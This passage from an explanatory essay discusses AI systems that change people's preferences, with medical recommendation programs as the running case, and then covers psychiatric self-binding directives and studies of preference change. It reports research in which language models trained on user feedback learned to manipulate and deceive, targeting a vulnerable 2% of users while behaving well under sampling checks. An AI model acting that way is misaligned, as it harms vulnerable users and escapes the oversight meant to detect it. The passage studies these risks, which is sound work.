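| Natural shifts reward | Those the person would probably have had at that step without the system | It gives no credit for helping people to develop better preferences, and can still cause unwanted influence |
| Constrained real-time reward | Current ones, but the system must leave preferences to develop as they would have without it | It may allow little except doing nothing |
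| Myopic reward | Current ones, looking only one step ahead | It misses later harm and can still cause unwanted influence |
| Privileged reward | One set that the designer considers correct | Someone has to choose the set, and the policy can still push the person away from it |
| ParetoUD | Every set the person could come to have | Doing nothing may be the only policy that qualifies |

The "UD" in ParetoUD stands for unambiguous desirability. A policy is unambiguously desirable if it scores at least as high as doing nothing under every reward function. ParetoUD picks an unambiguously desirable policy that no other such policy Pareto-dominates.

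A system that looks only one step ahead can still have an incentive to change people, even though it ignores later benefits, because some changes bring an immediate reward. A recommender that serves clickbait gets more attention today and loses the user's trust later, but a one-step system counts only today's attention. A medical program of this kind could choose an addictive painkiller because the relief comes before the craving.

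The initial-reward objective also fails in a less obvious way. Carroll and colleagues imagine a man, Charlie, who wants to drink two units of water a day but always drinks one less than he aims for, so he drinks one. Judged by his initial preferences, the best thing a system can do is make him anxious enough to aim for three, because he will then drink two. But he now scores his own situation at −5, down from −1.

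ParetoUD does nothing, or keeps to the default, in four of the paper's five main examples. In the fifth, Charlie's, it recommends making him anxious, which is surprising for an objective that is supposed to protect every version of a person. This seems to happen because each reward function gives a higher reward to two units of water than to one while holding Charlie's anxiety fixed, and none of them scores the change from calm to anxious. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their framework doesn't let people state preferences about such changes directly, and suggest adding this.

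All these examples are invented, and Carroll and colleagues assume that the system already has perfect information about the reward functions and how each action changes them. They argue that this assumption strengthens their conclusion, because choosing between objectives remains difficult even then.

There is some experimental evidence that systems learn to exploit such incentives, though only with simulated people. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) trained language models to earn good feedback from simulated users, and the models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive. When only 2% of the users were vulnerable, the models learned to identify and target them while behaving appropriately with everyone else. If a medical program did the same to 2% of patients, a hospital that checked a random sample of 30 conversations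 would find no affected patients more than half the time.

### Whose judgement should count

Suppose a patient can have treatment P, which changes what they want, or treatment Q, which doesn't. Each treatment has two scores:

| Treatment | By the patient's initial preferences | By the preferences that P produces |
|---|---|---|
| P | 3 | 8 |
| Q | 6 | 6 |

Initial preferences favour Q, by 6 to 3. Final preferences favour P, because a patient who takes P ends up scoring it at 8, while one who takes Q still scores Q at 6. With real-time preferences, the answer depends on how many visits the program plans for. If the patient scores P at 3 on the first visit and 8 from then on, Q leads by 12 to 11 over two visits, but P leads by 19 to 18 over three.

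The case for using the patient's earlier preferences is that the patient consented to treatment on the basis of them, and nothing the treatment does later can alter them. A fixed δ also assumes this. But people may misjudge what they have not experienced. In Slevin and colleagues' survey, people without cancer required a much higher chance of cure than patients did to accept harsh chemotherapy. If healthy people were held to their answers after they fell ill, many would go without a treatment they had come to want.

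The later self has lived with the result and may understand it better, but the treatment helped produce the approval. P hasn't simply made the patient easier to please, because Q still scores 6 under the new preferences. But an addictive drug would produce the same pattern, since it makes people want that drug in particular. To decide whether the 8 should count, a clinician would have to know what changed the preferences, for example whether the patient had learned something true about living with the side effects.

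A rule that protects every self depends on what would happen without treatment. If no treatment scores 4 by both sets of preferences, the rule excludes P because of the initial preferences, leaving only Q. If no treatment scores 2 by both, P and Q are both acceptable and neither dominates the other, so the rule doesn't choose between them. The designer could instead use a weighted average of the two sets of preferences, which would favor P if the later preferences had more than 60% of the weight. This threshold assumes that a point means the same to both selves. If the later scores were doubled, it would fall to 43%.

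The remaining option is to ask what the patient would have wanted without the system's influence. If there is a 70% chance that this patient would have developed the later preferences anyway, P is worth 0.3 × 3 + 0.7 × 8 = 6.5, which is more than Q. This approach needs a baseline, and medicine rarely has a neutral one. Untreated depression or mania also changes what people want, so a designer who uses "no treatment" as the baseline judges treatments by preferences the illness has shaped. Usual care is a more sensible baseline for a program that advises doctors, but the designer then accepts whatever influence doctors already have on patients' preferences.

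Lizotte and Laber let patients choose again at each visit, so each decision follows the patient's current preferences. This doesn't settle how to compare P and Q at the first visit. Carroll and colleagues, who draw on the philosopher Derek Parfit, doubt that any definition of the best policy will work in every case. They are more hopeful about finding acceptable compromises, because people manage to help friends whose wishes change, even without a theory of how to do it.

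### Self-binding directives

In psychiatry, some patients already arrange for an earlier preference to override a later one. A person with bipolar disorder may know from experience that during mania they will refuse treatment, run up debts and damage their relationships. While well, they can write a self-binding directive, also called a Ulysses contract, which gives advance consent to involuntary admission and treatment under stated conditions. *Opportunities and risks of self-binding directives*, a German study, points out that the person can't revoke the directive in the circumstances they wrote it for.

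The directive gives the earlier self authority only while the person lacks mental capacity, which is the ability to make treatment decisions based on one's own fundamental values and preferences. In DR-MDP terms, the person's current preferences apply while they have capacity and the preferences they recorded when well apply while they don't, so whoever assesses capacity decides which preferences count.

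*Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives* (Scholten, Efkemann and colleagues, 2023) compares the law in the Netherlands, Germany, and England and Wales. The Netherlands has explicit rules for these directives. The person must be at least 16 and write the directive with their clinician, and an independent physician must assess their capacity. The directive must describe when involuntary treatment should begin, what it should consist of, how long it may last and when it must stop. In Germany, advance directives are binding, but patients can't use them to set their own conditions for involuntary treatment. England and Wales have no specific law on self-binding directives. Under a proposed model, a person could request in advance that professionals assess them for involuntary admission when certain symptoms appear, but two doctors and a specialist social worker would still have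 to agree that admission was necessary.

Even in the Netherlands, where the law has existed since 2008, very few people complete a self-binding directive and clinicians rarely provide compulsory care on the basis of one, according to a Dutch interview study also called *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives*. The slow procedure may be part of the reason. Scholten and colleagues report that legal authorisation can take more than four weeks, by which time a manic episode may have done the harm the directive was meant to prevent.

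Many people with bipolar disorder support self-binding directives. *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder* (Gergel, Das and colleagues, 2021) analysed a British survey of 932 people who reported a diagnosis. Of these, 77% thought self-binding was a good idea, 10% thought it was not, and most of the rest were undecided. Among the supporters who gave usable reasons, 89% said that their thinking becomes distorted when they are ill. Being detained doesn't seem to have put people off, since 36% of these supporters had been detained at least once, compared with 25% of the opponents who gave reasons.

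The survey probably overstates support for self-binding. Only about 6% of the people on the charity's mailing list completed it or the version for carers. The question began by saying that some people think self-binding is a good idea, then asked whether clinicians should respect an advance care plan that the person no longer agrees with. It didn't mention force or detention, so some people who agreed may have pictured something milder.

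Of the 65 opponents who explained their view, 26 said that their thinking when unwell is still valid, so they rejected the premise of the practice, that the earlier preference is the real one. The UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities goes further, rejecting the notion of impaired decision-making capacity and calling for an end to all involuntary treatment. Some ethicists doubt that the person who signed the directive and the person in crisis are the same in the sense that consent requires, and others worry that the consent is out of date. Scholten and colleagues found that patients, professionals and other stakeholders seldom raised these two objections and worried more about practical matters, such as whether the hospital could find the document in an emergency.

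Capacity also raises problems in practice. King's College London's *A systematic review of the reasons behind self-binding directives* summarises critics' concerns that a person may be unwell when they write a directive, or that clinicians may later wrongly judge that they lack capacity. *Against Ulysses contracts for patients with borderline personality disorder* objects to contracts that clinicians would enforce while the patient is probably still legally competent. The review, *Self-binding directives in psychiatric practice*, responds with the idea of "capacity-sensitive" directives and calls for pilot projects with safeguards, including independent review.

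The case for self-binding is strongest when the person's judgement before a crisis agrees with their judgement after recovery. Gergel and colleagues cite a small body of research in which a substantial proportion of patients later considered their involuntary treatment justified. The treatment could have caused that approval, as with treatment P, but a patient who made a self-binding contract and still approves after recovery held the same view before the treatment began. Widdershoven and Berghmans see the contract as part of a continuing story in which doctor and patient try to make sense of recurring crises. On that view, they can revise the contract together after each crisis.

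None of this supports holding a patient to an old δ in ordinary treatment. Someone who minds weight gain more after gaining 10 kg hasn't lost capacity by changing their mind, so a program that kept them on drug A because of their first questionnaire wouldn't have that justification. A directive also doesn't remove the incentive to influence people. A program that helped a patient write one could influence the earlier preference instead of the later one. Critics already worry about relatives and professionals doing this, and Scholten and colleagues suggest involving a trusted or neutral person in the drafting.

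The only clinical evidence in this section comes from studies of self-binding directives, and these studies mostly record opinions. Scholten and colleagues cite findings that psychiatric advance directives reduce involuntary admissions, but those findings concern advance directives in general and don't show what the self-binding clause adds.

### Tests with people outside the clinic

Recent research has measured changes in people's preferences more directly, but not in patients making decisions about their own treatment. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked members of the public which of two hypothetical patients should get a kidney. They analysed answers from 404 people who completed at least three sessions over up to two weeks. Six pairs of patients appeared twice in every session. On average, people changed their answer to the same pair 6–20% of the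 time, and more often when the choice involved more trade-offs.

Keswani and colleagues also fitted a model to each person's answers in each session. Each person's models agreed less as the time between sessions grew, which random error alone wouldn't explain. Some participants' models changed because they considered fewer features of the patients. They may have settled on what mattered or grown tired of the task, and we can't tell which from their choices alone. Keswani and colleagues ask whether a system should follow the earlier preference, the later one, both or neither, and conclude that it depends on whether the change is arbitrary or reflects new values.

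Other studies look at whether AI systems change what their users want. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), people talked with an AI every day for 28 days, with some assigned personal topics and others non-personal ones. At the end, the personal-topic group had about three times the other group's odds of preferring an AI for sharing personal matters, after adjustment for initial preference. Their odds of preferring a human were 44% lower. This shift toward the AI would benefit a system that gained from being used.

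Preferences about AI can also look very stable. *PRISM-X* (2026) showed 530 people what they had written about 22 months earlier on how an AI should behave, and 92% agreed that it still represented their preferences. When the researchers invited participants to edit the text until it was right, they changed an average of 57 characters. But agreeing with one's own old answer is easier than producing it again, and people whose views have changed gradually may not notice the change.

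Researchers have to vary a system to measure its influence. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) randomly assigned people to AI systems that either sought a relationship with the user, to different degrees, or avoided one, and followed them over 20 sessions. A hospital could adapt this design by randomly varying how a program words its explanations while keeping the predicted outcomes the same. An interviewer who didn't know which wording each patient had seen would then ask about their trade-offs. If the groups' answers differed by more than chance would explain, the wording would be the cause. Asking the same questions before and after each randomised stage of a SMART would show how the treatments themselves change what patients want.
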